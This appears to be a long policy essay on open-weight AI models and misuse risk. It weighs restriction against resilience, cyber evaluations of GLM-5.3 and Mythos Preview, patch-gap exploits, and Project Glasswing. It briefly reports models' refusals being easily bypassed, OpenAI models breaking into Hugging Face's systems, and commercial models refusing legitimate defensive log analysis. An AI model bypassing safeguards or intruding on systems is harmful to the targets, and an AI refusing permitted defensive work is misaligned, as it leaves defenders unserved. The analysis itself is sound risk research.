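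For hosted models, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend filters, training models to refuse dangerous requests, and checking customers' identities. A virologist with a legitimate need could then get help that an anonymous user couldn't, and the company could cut off anyone who misused the model. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm. They expect each layer to cover gaps in the others, though layers can share weaknesses.

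They favour spreading technology widely when it helps defenders more than attackers, even if it has military uses, and restricting it when it helps attackers more and could be catastrophic. Google's Chrome browser gets frequent updates, so a tool that finds software flaws may help defenders fix Chrome's before attackers exploit them. A water treatment plant may run old software for years because it can't shut down for repairs, or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. The same tool could therefore help protect Chrome's users while endangering the plant's customers.

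The programme is part of a wider strategy in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects to deter attempts at AI dominance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that this strategy requires a project's defences to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing its models, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. That may be hard to achieve, particularly if some criminals learn to use the same methods as spies.

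### Whether resilience works better

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want policymakers to rely mainly on resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it occurs. They set out the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of measures:

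- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy skills that defence requires;
- taking steps that would help however AI develops;
- adding measures designed for AI that stays under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider non-proliferation infeasible because too many people already know how to build capable models. They also think it would probably be counterproductive, because restrictions would leave users dependent on a few developers, and a flaw in one model could then affect a huge number of products. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls non-proliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

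The chokepoint argument is strong against relying on restriction permanently. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone leaks a dangerous model or builds and releases an equivalent. The restriction then has a 41 percent chance of failing within five years and a 65 percent chance within ten. But if governments can build good defences in five years, it has a 59 percent chance of holding until those defences are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe non-proliferation as a way to give policymakers time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, so restricting access and building defences are more compatible than the dispute makes them seem.

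Governments may not use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their later essay that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They consider measures such as non-proliferation more burdensome and less effective than resilience, but warn that governments may have to fall back on them as a result of this reluctance.

Resilience works best against frequent, limited harms. If banks stop 95 percent of AI-assisted fraud, they prevent most of the losses. But if defences stop 95 out of 100 attempts to start a pandemic, five attempts still succeed. Defences against pandemics therefore also have to keep outbreaks small, as the air filters and masks do in Buterin's imaginary 2042. Barnett and Scher doubt that such defences can keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

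An attacker doesn't have to wait for everyone else to adopt an AI tool. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the same work, expects AI to transform society over decades. That may be right about hospitals and companies, which take years to reorganize their work. But the mathematical results of 2026 show how quickly new abilities can appear, and slow adoption could increase the danger if defenders start using AI after attackers do.

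### Surveillance that could itself bring ruin

Bostrom doubts that banning particular technologies or changing people's motives would protect the world from every black ball. He argues that such protection would require far stronger global governance and "preventive policing", the ability to stop almost any attempt at mass destruction before it happens.

He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and flags suspicious behaviour to officials, who can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Governments would have to build the system in advance, because they might have only days or hours to respond to a dangerous discovery.

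Bostrom admits that this would create a system of "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for any government that wanted to abuse it. A world government could also become a single point of failure, since whoever captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, but doesn't judge whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

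A permanent worldwide tyranny would also be ruin, so reducing the risk of mass destruction isn't enough to justify the Panopticon. If the Panopticon lowered the chance of extinction by two percentage points but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by three, it would raise the total risk of ruin. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, warns against relying too heavily on governance and doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears.

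In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds that repression could create more people who want to destroy civilization. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If oppressive surveillance increased the number of attempts at mass destruction tenfold, it would have to stop more than 90 percent of them to reduce the number that succeed. Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and a novel can show only that it's conceivable. Surveillance might also deter some potential attackers.

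Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, identify the ruinous ones, which Bostrom calls "black balls", and leave them undeveloped. A map could help people avoid a dangerous line of research while few are working on it. Attackers might also use it to find dangerous technologies, a problem Bostrom recognizes in risk assessment generally.

The objection about tyranny is convincing against constant monitoring of everyone, but weaker against tracking advanced chips or checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which affect far fewer people and reveal much less about them. Bostrom suggests starting with such limited measures. But if almost anyone could make a deadly pathogen at home with ordinary equipment, limited measures would fail, and people might have to choose between risking ruin from a pathogen and risking ruin from tyranny.

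### Danger without an attacker

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) argues that as societies become more complex and interdependent, a combination of failures could bring them down even if nobody invented a black ball or wanted to cause harm. For example, a power company's repair crews may need the phone network to coordinate, while the phone network needs electricity. Either could survive a short failure of the other, but if both fail for long enough, each may prevent the other from restarting.

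Preventive policing can't stop such a collapse, because there may be no attacker to catch, as in the CrowdStrike failure, which nobody intended. Spare capacity, manual procedures and looser connections between systems are better remedies. Manheim treats fragility as one way Bostrom's hypothesis could be true, so the danger he describes adds to the one from malicious people.

Efforts to prevent misuse could worsen this kind of fragility if they left hospitals, banks and power companies dependent on one or two AI providers. Governments could avoid this by keeping the supply of ordinary AI services varied while restricting the few capabilities that one person could use to cause ruin. This approach also answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, although restricting dangerous capabilities separately is harder when the same general model has useful ones too.

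### The assumptions that decide the matter

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. Even with practical safety measures, they put the chance above 10 percent both for dangerous capabilities and for extreme centralization of power. But a loss of just over $100 billion could count as a catastrophe in this survey. The world would easily survive such a loss, so the figures are weak evidence about the risk of ruin.

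Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures on both the risk of misuse and the risk of "lock-in", which means lasting harmful conditions such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Future | Risk of misuse | Risk of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| International halt to dangerous AI development | Low | Medium |
| American national project seeking global control | Low | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | Medium |
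| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Low | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by two researchers whose institute favours a halt. If the ratings are roughly right, preventing misuse doesn't have to increase the danger of dictatorship. Much depends on whether one government takes control or several restrain each other.

Whether to spread or restrict a capability depends mainly on how much damage one person could do with it and whether defences can keep up.

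| | Defences keep up | Defences lag behind |
|---|---|---|
| **One person can do limited damage** | Spread it widely | Spread it, but protect the likeliest victims first |
| **One person can cause ruin** | Spread it only once the defences are working | Restrict it while building defences |

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach fits the top row best, and Hendrycks and colleagues' programme fits the bottom right. One AI model may have abilities that belong in different cells, such as writing letters, finding flaws in browsers and designing viruses. A company that hosts the model can offer some of these abilities and block others, at least while its safeguards hold. Releasing the weights spreads all of them, so the decision to release has to depend on the most dangerous ability.

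## What capable open-weight models have shown so far

In 2026, Chinese companies released the weights of models that can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. These releases partly test the fear that spreading a dangerous capability leads to catastrophe. They test only a mild version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, because people can usually repair hacked software and restore the data.

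### How far open-weight models lag behind

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek.

The models first attempted 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in a program. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, while the hardest 8 typically need someone with at least ten years of it. The models then attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

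| Open-weight model | Closed models it matched on the 70 tasks | Result on the simulated network | Cost of one network run |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

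AISI concludes that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for one of these models, GLM-5.2, rating its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

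The network result is the weaker evidence because AISI has few such networks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and AISI can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. No staff defended the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated them.

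AISI gave the models the same limit on how much text they could process, but an attacker is more likely to be limited by money. A network run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, enough to buy 71 runs with V4-Pro at listed prices. The extra runs would help if they failed for different reasons, but not if the model always got stuck at the same step.

Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI easily got around these refusals. In biology, models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning, but filtering would probably be harder to apply to hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skills.

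### Why Mythos Preview became the yardstick

The lag that AISI measured is weak evidence of whether open-weight models can match a sudden jump at the frontier. One such jump came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. On one network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before.

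Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos’ cyber capabilities, so the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes two things an attacker must do, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw).

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had considered the two models equal, partly because they had seen results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests, which hid the difference between them.

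The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 3.6 times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million worth of AI use, so they were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work are a lower rate of false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

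Mythos Preview was a clear standard for judging open-weight models because Anthropic had treated wide access to it as dangerous. An open-weight model with similar abilities would give some evidence about whether Anthropic was right.

### Whether GLM-5.3 reached that level

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence.

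Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 was only two months old when GLM-5.3 came out.

It's less certain that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. The Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both models as strong at building complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain.

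Other results put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index to place it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 may be nearly as good as Mythos Preview at some kinds of exploit but worse at long attacks.

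Z.ai's own figures are harder to interpret. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 on a test called CyberGym, but Epoch AI had already judged that scores on that test were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models. Z.ai also counted 2,436 flaws that GLM-5.3 had found in 269 software projects. Of these flaws, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. The count doesn't establish that anyone used them in an attack.

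GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them 64 to 100 percent of the time, and none of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells Claude, but researchers at Epoch AI also met no resistance when they used GLM-5.3 to attack a web browser.

Stronger open-weight models were already on the way. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, another Chinese model, once its weights were public. By the end of October, Kimi K3's developer was preparing to release the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Judging by early figures, the successor might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

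### Attacking Firefox before users get the fix

When a developer fixes a flaw in public code, attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap.

The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. It produced a working exploit for all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Each exploit would have let an attacker read files on a user's computer. For the most recent versions, the model also needed a separate flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported this flaw to Firefox's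 developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. A lone criminal might not be able to afford that, but if one group did the work and shared it, others would pay only the $1,000. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed, though they think an attack might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

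The obvious remedy is to deliver fixes faster. If attackers need two days to exploit the flaw that a published fix reveals, users are exposed for five days when the fix takes seven days to reach them, and for one day when it takes three. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Developers can also keep a fix private until it is ready to send out. Neither remedy is much help to a water treatment plant that runs old software, because fixes take years to reach it.

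Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. An open-weight model has helped a defender at least once. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organization SaferAI, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

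### Lambert's claim and the October disclosures

On October 6, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings about open-weight hacking models were turning out wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little sign of serious harm. He also claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought the release would have led to more hacking, but by accelerating existing trends.

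The podcast host Rob Wiblin warned in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands. Later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

Later in October, people disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, that some called the month "Black October". On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He still distinguished the much heavier workload at technology companies from a failure of public infrastructure, which was not happening.

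Flaws, attacks and damage are easy to confuse in this dispute. The table separates them, using what was public by the end of October.

| | What happened | Connection to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Z.ai's 2,436, and many critical disclosures in October | Clear for Z.ai's count, unknown for most of the others |
| Attacks in tests | Six versions of Firefox; three of Irregular's 13 scenarios | Clear, but researchers ran them in controlled conditions |
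| Attacks on real targets | More reports of hacking, and overstretched response teams | Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly traced to GLM-5.3 on October 6 |
| Damage | A major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, among others | Not established, and hackers have targeted this industry for years |

The rise in disclosed flaws began before GLM-5.3 existed. It was already large in April and May, when defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software through Anthropic's programme. Open-weight models therefore can't have started the rise, though they may have added to it since August. A disclosure is often good news, because somebody has found the flaw and can fix it. But it also gives attackers a clue during the patch gap, so the rise can make software more dangerous for a few weeks even if it makes software safer in the long run.

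The lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that no attacks used it. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on private computers leaves no record with an AI company, and investigators may see only the resulting attack code. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in five serious attacks, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of being publicly traced to the model, there would be a 59 percent chance that none had been traced.

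The release of GLM-5.3's weights also doesn't test Lambert's claim about April, because selected defenders had by then been using Mythos Preview to fix software for more than four months. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of those repairs were made. The record since August is therefore better evidence about releasing such a model after defenders have had a head start than about releasing it without one.

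Lambert is right, though, that people who predict frequent and severe harm should have to say when they would admit they were wrong. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Criminals still have to reach their victims, avoid detection and profit from what they steal, and a better exploit helps little with some of these steps.

### Evidence on biological misuse

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. One person might do the most damage with biological weapons, but there is much less public evidence about them.

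Two early experiments found that AI models made little difference to people planning biological attacks. In January 2024, the research organization RAND reported on teams that had planned imaginary attacks with or without a chatbot. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had slightly improved the accuracy of 100 biologists and students on similar planning tasks, but not by a statistically significant amount. Both experiments used models far weaker than those of 2026, and neither tested whether people could carry out the laboratory work.

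*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the uses of AI people fear remain hypothetical. Terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, so most will probably keep using guns and explosives. The same preference could also lead them to use AI, since open-weight models are becoming cheap and easy to adapt. Growing and spreading a pathogen is still difficult, and that difficulty may protect people better than any lack of information. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, also tried to use biological weapons and failed.

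A defence that works for software may fail in biology. Mozilla can send a fix to its users within days, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Even if GLM-5.3 turned out to do little lasting damage as a hacking tool, that wouldn't show that an open-weight model with expert skill in virology would be safe.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, tries to make claims about such attacks easier to check. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also worked on the study of filtered training data. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and presents two imaginary scenarios.

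They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack of this kind may happen. These are better than vague warnings, which are consistent with almost any outcome, but they can be fully tested only after such an attack. A year without one would provide some evidence about how likely attacks are, but little about whether the predictions are right.

### How much a quiet period can show

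In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Taleb uses it for the mistake of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Someone who made this mistake about open-weight models would treat every month without a disaster as strong evidence of safety.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often one expected disasters. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that open-weight models cause disasters at a certain average rate and that they never cause any. Two months then pass without a disaster, roughly the time between the release of GLM-5.3's weights and Lambert's second post.

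| Feared rate of disasters | Chance of none in two months at that rate | Belief in that rate afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| One a month | 14% | 12% |
| One a year | 85% | 46% |
| One in ten years | 98% | 49.6% |

Two quiet months are therefore strong evidence against the prediction of a hacking disaster every month, provided people would have noticed the disasters and known their cause. They are almost no evidence against the prediction of an engineered pandemic once a decade, since ruling out even that rate with 95 percent confidence would take 30 years without such a pandemic. Developers will release many stronger models in that time, and one model's good record is little evidence that the next will be safe.

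Smaller events are more informative than disasters because they happen more often. Researchers can measure how quickly a model uses a new fix to develop an attack, how much this costs, and how many real attacks follow. If the cost of attacking a new version of Firefox fell from $1,000 to $10 within a year, that would be a reason to worry even if nobody had caused a disaster. A year in which faster updates made the same attack fail while models improved would be better evidence of safety than a few months without bad news.

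Such measurements work less well for pandemics, because researchers can't safely test the final steps and there have been few real attempts to cause one. Carpenter and colleagues propose developing detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes before estimating their probability and cost. The estimates would still be uncertain, but they would at least cover events that haven't happened yet.

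## Withholding a model, and whom that delays

By withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start of more than four months over anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3. But withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something as good elsewhere, and those may not be the people the developer wants to stop.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this problem into a mathematical model. A laboratory has an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders, and chooses among four policies:

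- Controlled access: the laboratory hosts the model and decides who may use it.
- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model immediately, and everyone can download the weights after a set time.
- Safeguarded open weights: everyone can download the weights immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the same, with hardly any safeguards.

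Withholding a model affects three groups differently. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal a model, copy one or buy access through a middleman. Opportunists attack only if a capable model is easy to get. Dispersed defenders are the many organizations and volunteers who maintain software, often with little money and no way around a restriction.

### Who finds a substitute first

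Under controlled access, adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ_S per year and defenders at a rate of λ_D. The average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 12.6 months on average and defenders about 17.1 months. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

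Commey compares the groups by calculating how long each can expect to have a substitute, counting earlier years more heavily than later ones. With a discount rate ρ, this time is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, it is 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. This time increases with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more time than defenders exactly when λ_S, the value for adversaries, is greater than λ_D, the value for defenders. If the laboratory released the weights at once, both groups would have the model from the first day and neither would have an advantage.

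This result nearly restates its assumptions, and Commey calls the derivations elementary. It is still useful because people who defend withholding often assume that it holds back attackers more than defenders. To know whether it does, they would need to measure both rates, which nobody has done.

### Why faster adversaries don't settle the question

Release also helps people who would otherwise have found no substitute. The table uses Commey's starting rates and assumes the model is equally useful to every group.

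| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year | Added by immediate release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Dispersed defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists | Close to 0% | Almost 100 points |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do, but opportunists gain the most. Whether the opportunists' gain outweighs the defenders' depends on how many opportunists there are and how much damage each can do. The model may also be more useful to one group than to another. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. Release then adds slightly more to the adversaries' capability than to the defenders' (0.68 against 0.61).

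Release also causes a one-time loss, because nobody can recall the weights. Suppose a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so withholding this one does nothing to stop it. Suppose also that release would let defenders prevent 0.3 units of harm a year and let opportunists cause 0.2, a net gain of 0.1. Discounted at 0.35 a year, that gain is worth 0.1/0.35 = 0.29 units over all future years. If the one-time loss is 0.38 units, it exceeds the gain, and the laboratory should still withhold the model.

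In a simplified version of the model, faster substitution by adversaries always makes release more attractive relative to control. Release may become the better policy above some rate of substitution, but it never does if opportunists are dangerous enough or the irreversible loss is large enough.

### How often each policy wins

At the starting values, the defender-first window does best, at −1.067 units of welfare, followed by safeguarded open weights at −1.112, controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation, since it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

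The starting values are illustrative and don't come from data, so Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges for each input. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy came out best.

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window or safeguarded open weights | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |
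| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In the reference ranges, safeguarded open weights won 43.6 percent of the time and the defender-first window 31.3 percent. Safeguarded weights also came first in the wide ranges, but only narrowly, with 33.4 percent to controlled access's 32.3 percent. Allowing more extreme values can therefore quadruple the apparent support for controlled access. The shares aren't probabilities that a policy is right, and some wins are almost ties, including 118 of the window's 642 wins in the reference ranges, which were by less than 0.01 units.

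Controlled access's share of wins varied less with how quickly adversaries find substitutes than with the level of opportunistic misuse. It won 25.3 percent of the time in the slowest quarter of the range for substitution and 12.9 percent in the fastest. For opportunistic misuse, its share rose from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter to 38.2 percent in the highest. In these results, what opportunists would do with an equivalent model matters at least as much as whether China or criminals will soon have one anyway, which is the focus of much of the public argument.

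### The chance that defenders finish first

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If m is the rate at which selected defenders finish, s the rate at which adversaries catch up and t the length of the window, the chance of success is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

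Suppose defenders need six months on average (m = 2), adversaries catch up at Commey's starting rate (s = 0.95) and the window lasts half a year. The chance that defenders finish first and within the window is 0.678 × 0.771, or about 52 percent. If adversaries instead need about five and a half months on average (s = 2.2), the middle of the range AISI measured for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking, the chance falls to about 42 percent. Both figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the second relies on a lag between release dates, which isn't the same as the time a particular attacker needs.

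With the faster adversaries, doubling the window to a year raises the chance only from 42 to 47 percent, while halving the defenders' average time to three months raises it to 62 percent. Beyond a certain point, a laboratory can therefore do more good by paying people to write and install fixes than by holding the model back longer.

The formula describes a single typical defender. If an attacker needs only one unprotected system, every defender must finish in time. In the second illustration, two defenders working independently have about a 22 percent chance of both finishing in time, and that chance falls as more defenders are added. Commey also leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders, so the real chances may be lower.

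### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, is the best-documented attempt at such a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the partners at the April 7 launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. One of the flaws fixed early on had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it.

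Anthropic didn't promise to publish the weights, so Glasswing was closer to controlled access with a growing list of users than to Commey's defender-first window. Other developers would decide when the head start ended. With no planned release, the chance of success is m/(m + s), or 68 percent in the first illustration and 48 percent in the second.

Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Anthropic's May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes totals of 1,596 reported and 97 fixed for flaws of every severity. Companies that repaired their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox,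 and customers of a separate Anthropic product, which used a weaker public model, fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks.

By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from the programme for April to July alone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thought the true number was higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. Verified flaws still have to be fixed before anyone is protected.

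The security company VulnCheck has been the programme's most persistent critic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public record of its open-source work as it stood on November 2. The record listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, it had gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Another 1,670 findings were duplicates, some perhaps because others had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

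In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) presents the 217 as the result of the whole programme. That is too harsh, since Mozilla alone had fixed more than that by May. VulnCheck itself had found 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and Anthropic updates its record only occasionally. Even so, open-source maintainers clearly haven't kept pace, and attackers can use a flaw in a shared library against everyone who relies on it.

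VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and inferred that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because the programme fixed the flaws before attackers knew about them.

These records don't give a usable value for m. Anthropic's May update puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That would make m about 26 and give a 92 percent chance of success even against the faster adversaries. But the average presumably covers only flaws that have been fixed, and it leaves out the time users take to install the fix. The hundreds of reports still waiting in May point to a much lower m.

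### The defenders who were left out

The first group of partners included few organizations in power, water or healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations, many of them in these industries, would join from over 15 countries. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. If the number is 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them by then. But counting organizations understates its reach, because a fix by Microsoft or Apple protects customers who never had access to the model.

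Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of that announcement. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than three months after the announcement. If GLM-5.3 is an adequate substitute, which is disputed, the hospitals and water companies that joined in June had one season to prepare.

An AI company's model may also refuse to help defenders who have an account with the company. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. According to Commey, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and the staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. This was one incident, and Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused. It recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted, locally run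 model ready as a backup.

Anthropic has since tried to reduce this problem by offering vetted security teams three levels of access. The Hacker News reports that in one test on attack scenarios, the safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 for teams with basic defensive access and none for teams authorized to simulate attacks. A small water company might still struggle to pass the vetting or to employ anyone who could use the model.

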